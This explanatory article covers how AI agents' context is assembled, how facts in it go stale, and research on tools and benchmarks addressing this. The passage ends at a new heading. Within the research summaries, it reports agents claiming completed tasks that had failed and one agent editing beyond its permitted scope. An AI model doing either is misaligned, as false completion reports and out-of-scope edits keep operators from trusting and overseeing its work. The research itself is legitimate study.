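# Limited context in AI agents, and how operators keep track of what each agent can see

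## What an AI agent can see when it acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, receives the result, and chooses again until the task is complete. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the input for each step, carries out the actions and stores the history. The operator is the person who gives the agent its task, supervises it and is responsible for what it does.

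At each step, the model can use only what it learned in training and the input the harness gives it, which is called the agent's context. It cannot use a decision from yesterday's meeting or a file the agent has not opened unless something has put that information in the context. Saying that an agent "sees" a fact means only that the fact is in its context.

An agent's context may lack a fact needed for the task, contain an outdated version of it, or no longer include an instruction that was there an hour earlier. The operator can rarely read the whole context, so they may also be wrong about what it contains and leave out a warning because they think the agent already has it. Both problems become harder to catch when one person runs several agents, since each has its own context.

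### One step of the loop

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a convenient example because its code is open and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what it does at each stage. The harness and OpenAI's server place several items before the operator's request in the model's input. The first is a system message, whose content the server controls. It is followed by descriptions of the available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments, and then by the general instructions for the model in use. The harness then adds a message about permissions (which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask first), any instructions the operator has saved in settings or project files, and a note of the current folder. The request comes last. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, followed by those of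 the developer, the user and the assistant, which is the model itself.

The model answers with either a message to the operator, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder". The model cannot open a file by itself, so the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output (the tool observation) to the list, and sends the list back to the model. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so most of what it reads in a long task may be text that no person wrote for it.

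### Why the harness sends everything again

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them, so the model retains nothing from one call to the next. If the harness dropped the output of the seventh call before making the eighth, the model would have no record that anyone had opened the file. Its only information about the current task is what the harness sends with each call.

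OpenAI's interface lets a harness refer to an earlier response instead of resending it, in which case the server stores the conversation. Bolin explains that Codex does not use this option, partly because some customers do not let OpenAI store their data. Because Codex resends the conversation at each step, the total amount sent grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that starts with 8,000 tokens (the units of text in which models read and write) and adds 700 at each of 20 steps finishes with a context of 22,000 tokens, but the harness has by then sent about 293,000. Caching reduces the computation needed, because the server can reuse its earlier work on an opening stretch of text that has not changed. The harness must still send that text, because caching does not give the model any memory of it.

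Memory, meaning information stored outside the context and loaded when needed, lets an agent carry facts from one session to another. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, calling the context window an agent's working memory and counting both the trained weights and outside sources as long-term memory. An operator most needs to distinguish what the system has stored from what it has loaded. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of notes from earlier sessions. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the harness loads the first 200 lines or the first 25 kilobytes of that file, whichever limit it reaches first, so a note on line 201 stays on disk but doesn't enter the context. The same harness at first gives the model only the names of some tools and a one-line description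 of each "skill", a packaged set of instructions for a particular job, and loads the full text when the model calls for it.

### The context written as a sequence

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give a compact notation for all this. Before step t, the context is

C_t = (p, a_1, o_1, ..., a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})

where p is the prompt, a_i is the action at step i and o_i is the tool observation that came back. Suppose an operator asks an agent to raise the timeout in a settings file, config.yaml, to the maximum that another file, limits.md, allows. The prompt p then covers everything the harness loaded at the start together with this request.

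| Step | Context before the step | Action | Tool observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C_1 = (p) | a_1: read limits.md | o_1: "maximum timeout: 60" |
| 2 | C_2 = (p, a_1, o_1) | a_2: read config.yaml | o_2: "timeout: 30" |
| 3 | C_3 = (p, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2) | a_3: change the timeout to 60 | o_3: "file saved" |

Given the context C_4 = (p, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3), the model reports that the timeout is now 60. C_4 still contains the line "timeout: 30", which the agent's edit has made untrue. Liu and colleagues stress that tool observations are snapshots, so the file can change while the copy in the context stays the same.

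The formula simplifies how real harnesses work. When Claude Code reads a file in certain folders, it also loads any project rules that apply there, so more than the file's text enters the context. The formula also doesn't account for text leaving the context, which happens when the harness shortens a long history.

### How much fits, and what fills it

The context window is the largest context a model accepts. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words for its Gemini models, so a million tokens is roughly 600,000 to 800,000 words. Windows of that size are now standard among the leading developers. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, among others, and 200,000 for older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be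 input and 128,000 output. Google's *Gemini models* lists separate limits for the older Gemini 3 Pro of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens.

Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, so a larger context window solves only part of the problem. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, recalls the hope in late 2024, when windows were growing from about 128,000 tokens to a million, that developers could put everything in and let the model work out what was relevant. Of Anthropic's models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 receive a running count of the space left in the window. When the input is too long for the window, Anthropic's API returns an error, whereas a chat application may drop the oldest messages without notice.

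A working session can use far less than the full context window. In an example Anthropic published for Claude Code, an operator asks for a fix to a login bug, asks for research into session timeouts and a second fix, and then commits the changes. The example's illustrative token counts add up as follows.

| What entered the context | Tokens | What the operator's terminal shows |
|---|---:|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Nothing |
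| Project and personal instruction files | 2,120 | Nothing |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 680 | Nothing |
| Environment details, tool names, skill descriptions | 850 | Nothing |
| Reports from an automatic formatter | 220 | Nothing |
| Four source files | 6,900 | One line each |
| Search results and test output | 1,800 | A brief mention |
| Two files of project rules | 670 | One line each |
| Instructions for committing the changes | 620 | A brief mention |
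| Delegation of research and the report that came back | 500 | A brief mention |
| The agent's explanations and edits | 3,400 | Full text |
| The operator's two requests | 85 | Full text |
| A status command that the operator ran, with its output | 180 | Full text |
| **Total** | **22,225** | |

The harness had loaded 7,850 of these tokens before the operator typed anything, and the two requests make up less than 0.5 per cent of the total. The whole session would take up 11 per cent of a 200,000-token window and about 2 per cent of a million-token one. Either window would have ample room left, so if this agent lacks a fact, it is because nobody supplied it and no action fetched it.

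### Four ways a needed fact can fail an agent

In the timeout task, the agent needs one fact, the maximum in limits.md. There are four ways it can end up with the wrong number in config.yaml.

| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The fact never entered the context | The agent does not open limits.md, and the model writes 120 as a plausible value | Supplying the fact |
| The harness removed it | The agent read "60" early in a long session, and a later summary of the history left the number out | Loading it again |
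| It is out of date | The context says 60, but a colleague has since lowered the maximum to 45 | Reading the source again |
| It is present but unused | The context correctly says 60, and the model writes 120 anyway | Checking the edit against the source |

These remedies are not interchangeable. Repeating the limit to a model that already has it in its context may not help, and telling an agent to consult its notes is harmful when those notes are out of date.

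The failure is also hard to diagnose from the trace, the full record of an agent's inputs, actions and observations. An operator who searches it will find the line about the maximum in every case except the one where the agent never opened limits.md. This shows that the model received the line at some point, but not whether the line was still in the context at the step that went wrong. Some developer features deliberately increase the difference between the record and the context. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for September 2026 describe a system message that the model receives for one turn only and that then stays in the history without taking up any tokens, so someone reading the history later would see an instruction that the model no longer receives.

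One of the four failures is not using a fact that is plainly in the context, and Aghzal and colleagues measured something close to this. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on live websites, and on each page gave it a list of the available actions. Over 300 episodes the model produced 2,071 actions, and 32.6 per cent of them were not on the list. The most common error was trying to use a control, such as "Search" or "Find", that fitted the model's plan but did not exist on the page. A simple classifier could predict these errors fairly well from the model's internal activity before the model had written any of its answer (an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This suggests that the model had often settled on the action before writing it. A model of this size is weak by present standards, so the error rate can't be assumed to hold for current agents. But the result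 shows that putting a fact in the context doesn't guarantee that the model will act in line with it.

The harness can add to the difficulty by leaving outdated information in the context. Bolin reports that when the working folder changes during a Codex session, the harness appends a new message instead of editing the old one, because editing earlier text would invalidate the cache. The context then lists both folders, and the model must use the later one.

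Breunig has a different list of four problems, all caused by bad or surplus material already in the context. An error may get in and the model may keep referring to it (he calls this poisoning), the context may grow so long that it crowds out what the model learned in training, irrelevant details may sway the answer, or instructions may conflict. His example of poisoning comes from Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro on a Pokémon game, where the model spent many hours trying to get tea for a guard. The guard wants tea in the 2004 remake but lemonade in the original. The two lists partly overlap, since an outdated value can also poison everything that follows it, but an operator checking whether an agent has what it needs has to start from the needed fact and find out where it is.

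### Who sees what on the same job

Anthropic's example session also shows how much agents working on the same job can differ in what they see. To research timeouts, the main agent started a subagent, a second agent with its own context. The subagent received a 120-token task description written by the main agent, but none of the earlier conversation. Its context came to 9,890 tokens, including 6,100 tokens of source files, and it returned a 420-token report.

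| Item | Main agent | Subagent | Separate agent | Operator's terminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project instruction file | Yes | Own copy | Own copy | No |
| Notes from earlier sessions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Request to fix the login bug | Yes | No | Only if the operator repeats it | Yes |
| Text of the login code | Yes | No | Only if it opens the file | File name only |
| Text of the session code | No | Yes | Only if it opens the file | No |
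| Subagent's report | Yes | Yes | No | A brief mention |

No single column includes everything in the others. The operator sees the least text but knows things that none of the agents know, such as that the other session exists or what the colleague who changed the limit said in conversation. Some of the material is unreadable to the operator. Codex sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each request in encrypted form, which OpenAI's server can read but the operator cannot, although a summary may accompany it. Anthropic lets developers choose a setting that returns the reasoning blank, with short progress updates in its place.

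The operator therefore works from an estimate of what a given agent can see and has been told, called the operator's model of that agent. The model may include a fact that the context lacks, in which case the operator leaves out an instruction the agent needed. It may also omit something the context contains, such as an old note loaded at the start, and then the operator does not think to check whether that is causing the agent's behaviour. The model tends to become less accurate as a task goes on, because every step adds an action and an observation to C_t, but the operator updates the model only when they look at the context.

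Claude Code has a command that breaks the current context down by category, which helps operators see how full it is. It is harder to keep track of which agents have a particular fact in their context. If the maximum timeout drops to 45 and the operator tells only the main agent, the separate agent may still be working from the 60 it read that morning. A subagent will have whichever figure the main agent wrote into its task, if any.

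## When facts in the context go out of date

The outdated line "timeout: 30" did no harm in the timeout task, because the record of the agent's own edit came right after it. The risk is greater when a colleague or another agent changes the file. The context then holds only the old value, and the agent will keep using it unless it happens to read the file again.

Agents do not reliably reread information as time passes. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared agents' decisions with people's judgments about whether the agent should call a tool or answer from what it already had. Agents relied on old results for too long in some cases and made needless calls in others. Adding timestamps to the messages did not make their choices match people's.

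### What makes an observation stale

Liu and colleagues define a stale observation in the notation introduced earlier, with C_j as the context before step j and o_i as an earlier tool observation. Let R be a source such as a file or a database record, and let read_j(R) be what the agent would get by reading it at step j. If o_i came from reading R, then

o_i is stale at step j if and only if o_i ∈ C_j and o_i ≠ read_j(R).

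Under this definition, an observation is stale only if the old reading is still in the context. If the harness has removed it, the agent lacks the fact. The new reading must also differ from the old one, so if the agent read only lines 1 to 40 of a file, a change to line 300 does not make its observation stale.

A stale observation does not always produce a wrong answer. In an example that Liu and colleagues built with OpenHands, an open-source harness, an agent maintains the code of a shop that ships orders above a certain total for free. The agent reads a configuration file in which FREE_SHIPPING_THRESHOLD is 100. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50, but the agent does not see the edit. When asked whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly says no, because 60 is less than 100. For orders below 50 or above 100, the agent would have answered correctly despite the stale value.

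| Order total | Answer from the context (threshold 100) | Answer from the file (threshold 50) | Outcome |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 40 | Not free | Not free | Correct |
| 60 | Not free | Free | Wrong |
| 120 | Free | Free | Correct |

An agent with the outdated threshold gives wrong answers only for orders from 50 up to just under 100. An operator who spot-checks the agent with an order of 120 gets a correct answer whether or not it has the current threshold.

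### How Concord repairs the context

Liu and colleagues address this problem with Concord, a software layer between the harness and the sources an agent reads. The idea comes from computer processors, which keep local copies of data in caches and must discard or update a copy when the original changes. Concord treats each tool observation as such a copy.

When the harness adds an observation to the context, Concord records which source the text came from, which version and lines the agent read, and where the text sits in the context. It indexes these records in both directions, so it can start from a changed file and find every observation taken from it, including those in other agents' contexts. In the prototype, a file's version is its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does.

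When a source changes, Concord looks up the observations that depend on it and checks whether the edit overlaps the lines the agent read. If it does, Concord marks the observation as stale and applies one of four policies. It can refresh the text by rereading the source, add a warning to the text, leave the text out of later prompts, or force the agent to reread the source before continuing.

The prototype chooses a policy by the size of the change. It replaces the old text in place if the two versions score at least 0.78 on a measure of similarity, or if they have the same number of tokens and differ in at most a fifth of them (or two, if that is more). After a larger change, it leaves the old text out of the prompt and tells the agent to read the file again. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 50 changes one number in one line, so Concord would probably replace that line, and the model's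 next input would not contain the 100.

### Testing Concord against a simple warning

To test this, Liu and colleagues took 40 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, and saved the documents as files. Before each run, they changed a fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered sentence, the test software restored the original, so the error remained only in the agent's context. They counted an answer as recovered if it matched the original file.

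The paper compares Concord with three alternatives. In the unrepaired condition, the old text stayed in the context. In the alert condition, the harness added a notice that a particular file had been modified. In the diff condition, the agent had an extra tool that showed the old and new wording, and it had to use this tool to see the latest change before answering. Further runs with unchanged files show how well the models do on the questions themselves.

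| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, three models together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change to the files | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 | 915,990 |
| Unrepaired | 20/40 | 15/40 | 24/40 | 1,561,082 |
| Alert | 26/40 | 23/40 | 31/40 | 1,661,841 |
| Diff | 36/40 | 31/40 | 38/40 | 2,645,882 |
| Concord | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 | 1,417,411 |

Concord used 46.4 per cent fewer tokens than the diff condition and about 9 per cent fewer than leaving the context unrepaired.

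The alert did poorly because it reported that a file had changed but did not include the new text. In the complete records for GLM 5.2, the agent reread a file after the alert in 18 tasks and answered 17 of them correctly. It did not reread a file in the other 22 tasks, and it answered only 6 of those correctly. In 14 of those 22, the alert arrived only when the agent was already trying to answer. The diff condition supplied the new wording only when the agent requested it, which it did at least twice in 21 of the 40 tasks. Concord required no action from the model when the change was small, because the corrected text was already in the next input.

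The same limitation applies when an operator types "config.yaml has changed" into a session. The operator can remove the step at which GLM 5.2 most often failed by giving the new value or telling the agent to read the file first.

### What Concord does not catch

A perfect score on 40 constructed tasks is weak evidence of performance in ordinary work. The agents could only search, read files and answer, all the sources were local files, and the changes were short substitutions, the kind Concord handles best. Liu and colleagues expect large rewrites, repeated updates and observations drawn from several sources to require more re-reading and cost more.

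The prototype also detects only changes made through apply_patch, the editing tool it monitors. If a colleague edited the shop's configuration file in an ordinary text editor, Concord would miss the change. A fuller version could listen for file system notifications or query a database at intervals, though querying might miss changes made between queries. Even when Concord corrects an observation, it does not correct the conclusions the agent has already drawn from it. For example, if the agent has written "orders under 100 pay for shipping" in a plan, Concord leaves that sentence unchanged.

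Concord may also require extra computation that the token counts don't show. Codex leaves earlier text unchanged to keep its cache valid, but Concord edits that text by design, so the server may have to reprocess everything after the edit.

A developer's blog post, *Stateless LLMs and memory-mutating agents*, proposes avoiding snapshots. The harness would put the current contents of selected files into every request, and the agent would add files to the selection or remove them. The agent would then see edits made in a text editor, but only to the selected files. The post reports no measurements and describes an agent that was still being built.

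Neither approach helps when the source is unchanged but what it describes has changed. For example, a project's instruction file may give a test command that no longer finds any tests. The agent has the latest version of the instruction, so nothing in the context is stale by the definition above. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested coding agents on this case and found that the outdated command could fail quietly, because a run that executes no tests can look like a success. This false pass matters more than the few extra tool calls the old command may cause. Claude Sonnet made 7.8 calls per run with the old command and 5.8 with the right one, but this comparison was exploratory and did not hold up after correcting for the number of estimates.

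### Coding agents when the project changes

In a more realistic test, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how 17 coding agents handle changes that arrive in the middle of a task. The researchers ran each agent up to a chosen point, saved its history and files, and continued twice from that state, once with no change and once with a relevant change, such as a colleague's edit, an expired session or a revised goal. Because the two continuations share the same past, comparing them shows whether an agent failed because of the change or could not have done the task anyway.

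All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35 per cent of the unchanged continuations and 24.79 per cent of the changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62.01 to 18.33 per cent. In one of the 12 families of change, the agent's evidence described an earlier state of the project, and the agent had to get new evidence before editing or declaring the work finished. Every system scored zero in that family on the main measure, which normally requires success in both continuations.

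That zero shows that the agents did not check as required, though some of their code may still have been correct. An agent fails if it misses any check that applies, including whether it looked at the current state again. In a case that Huang and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6 Sol edited code in scikit-learn and the original tests passed, but the agent had not consulted the source of its evidence again after the edit, and its changes also went beyond the permitted scope.

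Huang and colleagues then helped five of the systems in stages. They first notified the agent of the change, then gave it a fresh reading of the current state, and finally removed the dialogue from before the change. Together, the three measures raised the score by 6 to 9 percentage points. Removing the old dialogue brought the largest gain in four of the five systems, which fits Concord's advantage over an alert. Final scores were only 11 to 18 per cent, so outdated text explains at most part of the difficulty.

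### Repeating a call that used to work

Agents sometimes repeat their earlier behaviour even when the context contains newer information that contradicts it. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents schedule an event in a small calendar service, which took the participants in a field called "attendees". The field's name then changed to "guests". For the second event, the agents received an updated tool description that listed "guests", but they often wrote "attendees" anyway. The service accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event with no participants.

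With complete documentation available, agents that had never used the service succeeded in 88 to 100 per cent of tasks. Agents with experience of the old version succeeded in 49 per cent when the tool description listed the new fields or values, and in as few as 26 per cent in other conditions. When the documentation gave a number's permitted range but not its meaning (for example, whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest), agents with no experience succeeded in 63 per cent of tasks, those with current experience in 100 per cent, and those with outdated experience in 23 per cent.

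Xu and colleagues trace the failures to a lack of checking. At most 6 per cent of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. Announcing the update barely helped. Having the agent read back the stored result after each write was effective, though it more than doubled the number of calls to the model. Operators would find these failures hard to notice, because in 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation the agent reported that the task was done.

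The services in this study were designed to accept outdated requests, but many real services would return an error that gives the agent a reason to look again. None of the six models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) tested some models from these companies and counted how often agents called a command that had stopped working after the mapping of their tools changed. Claude Sonnet 5 made 2.33 such calls per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A memory of earlier findings reduced the figure for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 0.44 but raised it for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2.38 to 2.76, so stored experience can either help an agent adapt or keep it using the old mapping.

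### Stale binding: the old value next to the new one

In the shop example, the new threshold was missing from the context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) study cases where the context contains both the old and new values. They call it "stale binding" when an answer gives an old value of the right variable. If a user's meal preference has changed from gluten-free to Mediterranean, answering "gluten-free" is stale binding, while answering with the user's taste in music is a different kind of error.

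The Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM) benchmark contains conversations, decisions and logs in which values change under explicit rules, so a program can determine the current value and identify which wrong value a model gave. The same researchers also ran a simpler test, in which a text reassigns a variable a varying number of times. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered almost perfectly when there were no reassignments and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of that variable. Length alone can't explain the decline, because unrelated lines kept the texts equally long.

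Larger models can handle more updates. GPT-4o began to fail at 64 old values. With 256 old values, it gave outdated answers to 32 of 36 questions even when it could reason briefly first, whereas GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly. A plain list of changes to one value is therefore no longer a hard test for recent models.

A test's format can also hide a model's use of outdated facts. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answers or chose from a list, but old preferences made up 82.1 per cent of its errors when it wrote answers and 29.4 per cent when it chose them.

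### Why the old value can win

When Qwen and Llama answered with an old value, the current value was still recoverable from their internal activity, which suggests they had not lost it. Guo and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from that activity. In these cases, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen and 82.2 per cent in Llama, compared with between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent when the labels were shuffled. However, a probe cannot show that the model uses the value.

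Guo and colleagues attribute the error to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. For the attention that falls on any value of the variable, they measure the share going to old values:

ρ_old = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

Here A_old and A_current are the total attention on the old and current assignments. After an adjustment for length, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher in Qwen when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues call this shift attention drift.

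That is only a correlation, so they also intervened in the models. In Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test every part separately, they switched off the attention heads (the units that compute attention) that most favoured old values. This corrected 38.4 per cent of the errors on examples they had not used to choose the heads, compared with 8.7 per cent when they switched off randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

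A simplified model with a single layer shows how old values can win by number. Suppose the model copies one of the values in its context, with a probability equal to the attention that value receives. If s_c is the attention score of the current value, s_1 to s_k are the scores of k old values, and T is a constant that sets how strongly differences in score count, then

P(current) / P(any old value) = e^(s_c/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + ... + e^(s_k/T)).

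Each additional old value makes the denominator larger, so the current value gets a smaller share of the attention even if its score stays the same. If the current value gets three times as much attention as any single old one, the model will output it 75 per cent of the time against one old value, but only a third of the time against six. The current value is also not guaranteed a higher score for coming last, because of the way these models encode position. Real models have many layers and do more than copy, so this explanation shows how the error could arise but doesn't prove that it arises this way in a large model.

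Repeating an old value close to the question can make a model more likely to answer with it. Guo and colleagues tested a remark that explicitly described the old value as out of date. When they moved it nearer to the question, Qwen gave the old value 36.7 per cent of the time, up from 14.8 per cent. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. At least with small models, it is risky to write "the limit used to be 60" just before asking for the limit.

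Guo and colleagues corrected most of these errors by redirecting attention inside the model, but this requires access to the model's internals and a program that has already identified the current value. They compared this method with stating the current value just before the question, which any operator can do. The reminder improved all seven models they tested, but it is not dependable. Mistral-7B went from 5.4 to 98.4 per cent correct, while Llama-3.1-8B went from 41.7 to only 65.4 per cent.

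### When the agent has to work out the current value

Frontier models still fail when they have to work out the current value from a long record. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and asked what a given slot now contained. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses hit the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when they received the final state instead of the log.

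In a harder version, some operations take effect only when a later line confirms them. One log records a pending exchange of parcels among four slots at line 876 and confirms it at line 1007. The exchange puts parcel P7238 in slot S14, but Opus 4.8 answered P7888. These tests require more than choosing between an old and a new value, because the answer isn't written anywhere in the log and one early mistake can make everything after it wrong.

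*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) studied a smaller version of the problem in which the agent also had to act. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive and leave locked files alone. During the task, it is told when a file's lock has been switched, but not whether the file is now locked or unlocked. The full history stays in the context throughout. The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with written reasoning on or off.

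When Qwen3-8B did not reason before each command, 22.8 per cent of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one, compared with 1.4 to 2.3 per cent when it did. Keeping the reasoning from earlier steps in the context gave little further benefit in these short tasks but helped in tasks twice as long.

Notes from earlier steps could even cause errors once they were out of date. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 of these cases when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it moved the file in 21. In a repeat of that last condition, labelling each event with its place in the sequence and telling the model that each one was separate cut the errors from 26 to 13.

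Models showed the same bias towards the old value when asked directly. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, whether particular files were locked, and scored its answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.99 when the last stated value still held. When an odd number of switches had reversed that value, it scored 0.28, so it systematically favoured the outdated value. Reasoning raised the score to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B but left Qwen3.5-9B at 0.56.

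The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 suggest that a harness should compute the current state and put it in the context. Mouseli and Moayedi also tried this, placing a correct table of every file's lock and location just before the command. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B then aimed 32 per cent of its attempted moves at locked files, down from 49 per cent, but it attempted far more moves, so violations rose from 21 to 32. When the model wrote its own reasoning instead, there were 3 violations. A correct state in the context was enough for the large models to answer a question, but it did not stop a small model from breaking the rule when it acted without reasoning.

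### Stored memories that are no longer true

An agent's memory can bring outdated facts back into the context. When a fact changes, the memory store may keep both versions, and the search that fills the context can return the outdated one. For example, a store might contain a statement that the cyclist Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he rides for TotalEnergies. Both match the question "Which team does Sagan ride for now?" about equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested searches of this kind on real facts that had changed over time, and a standard similarity search ranked an outdated version first for 53 per cent of the questions.

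Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first 92.5 per cent of the time. But the older version usually remained in the results, and one of the two models Murshed used to answer the questions did worse with sorted results than with unsorted ones. Overwriting the old statement when the new one arrives removes the older version, provided the system can tell that both describe the same fact. A method that matched full names returned the current version first for 97.2 per cent of questions, but for only 16.9 per cent when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard.

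Sagan's two teams at least contradict each other openly. In Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), *STALE*, the benchmark covers changes that nobody states. A user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The second message says nothing about cycling, but a sensible assistant would stop planning bicycle commutes. Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict. If an earlier message m_o supports a belief v_o(a) about some attribute a of the user, a later message m_n creates an implicit conflict when

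m_n ⊨_K ¬v_o(a),

that is, when m_n together with general knowledge K implies that the belief no longer holds, and no message after m_o says so outright. Some conflicts concern a single attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change to one attribute undermines a belief about another, as the broken leg does with the commute.

STALE contains 400 such conflicts, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens, and asks three kinds of question about each. A state resolution question asks directly whether the old belief still holds ("does the user still commute by cycling?"). A premise resistance question is worded as if the old belief were still true, for example by asking for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. A policy adaptation question mentions neither message and asks for something that depends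 on the change, such as a commute plan for the week. Another language model grades the answers, and it agreed with human judges in 95.8 per cent of the cases checked.

| Question (% correct) | Conflict | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.4 | LightMem | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| State resolution | Same attribute | 92.0 | 76.0 | 35.0 | 52.5 | 91.0 |
| State resolution | Linked attribute | 69.0 | 42.0 | 9.0 | 21.5 | 89.0 |
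| Premise resistance | Same attribute | 30.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 78.0 |
| Premise resistance | Linked attribute | 14.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Policy adaptation | Same attribute | 71.0 | 39.0 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| Policy adaptation | Linked attribute | 55.0 | 23.0 | 17.0 | 7.5 | 43.0 |
| **Overall** | | **55.2** | **31.3** | **15.7** | **17.8** | **68.0** |

The first three systems are models that received the conversation history directly. LightMem and CUPMEM are memory systems built around GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7 per cent by itself.

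The low scores for premise resistance matter most to operators. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognised a change to a single attribute when asked about it, but in 70 per cent of cases it went along with a request that assumed the change had not happened. An operator whose information is out of date will tend to phrase requests this way, and the agent's compliance will then seem to confirm the outdated information.

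These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Some of the expected answers are also disputable. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot and mentions relentless dry heat. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user has left Portland, but the user might only be travelling.

LightMem's records show that finding the new information was only part of the problem. When a new message arrived, the related old entry was among the three closest matches in 60.5 per cent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3 per cent of those old entries for updating. The old entries then stayed in the store alongside the new ones. On the premise resistance questions, LightMem retrieved the new information 77.5 per cent of the time but still answered 99 per cent wrongly.

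### Deciding what is still true before storing it

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, a prototype memory system, to settle such conflicts when new information arrives instead of leaving them for the model to resolve when it answers a question. It first extracts possible changes from each new session. For each older entry that might be affected, a language model then decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current value is unknown.

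CUPMEM also searches areas of the user's life that the change could affect, because similar wording alone would not connect a broken leg to a bicycle commute. For a health problem, it checks entries about activities and travel. When answering a question, the model may rely only on entries marked as active. If the question assumes something marked as stale, CUPMEM blocks that assumption.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, with the largest gains on premise resistance. But CUPMEM scored well below Gemini 3.1 Pro on policy adaptation, so keeping an accurate record did not ensure that the model used it when planning.

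*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CUPMEM with a larger model, Qwen3.5-122B, on a small set of the linked-attribute conflicts from STALE. CUPMEM scored 80.56 per cent overall and 75 per cent on policy adaptation, which suggests that the weaker model explains some of the earlier shortfall, although the two tests were not identical. It used about 1.99 million tokens per episode, compared with roughly 217,000 for simpler memory methods that scored 30 to 33 per cent.

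Their own system, TRACE, checks memories only when an agent rejoins a task after others have continued it. It compares what the agent knew on leaving with what has changed since. It first removes entries that a later record explicitly replaces, then looks for entries that a change undermines indirectly. TRACE scored 58.89 per cent on the same conflicts and used about 500,000 tokens per episode. It brought no consistent improvement over ordinary storage on Memora, a benchmark in which updates explicitly replace old facts, so the extra checking helped only when nobody had recorded that the old fact no longer held.

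## What is lost when a long history is shortened

The harness sends old messages to the model again at every step, which costs money and makes it harder for the model to find what it needs, even when those messages are still true. Harnesses therefore use compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version. Compaction usually keeps enough for the agent to continue its task, but it much less reliably keeps standing rules, which are instructions meant to hold for the whole task, such as "ask before deleting".

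### Why shorten a history that still fits

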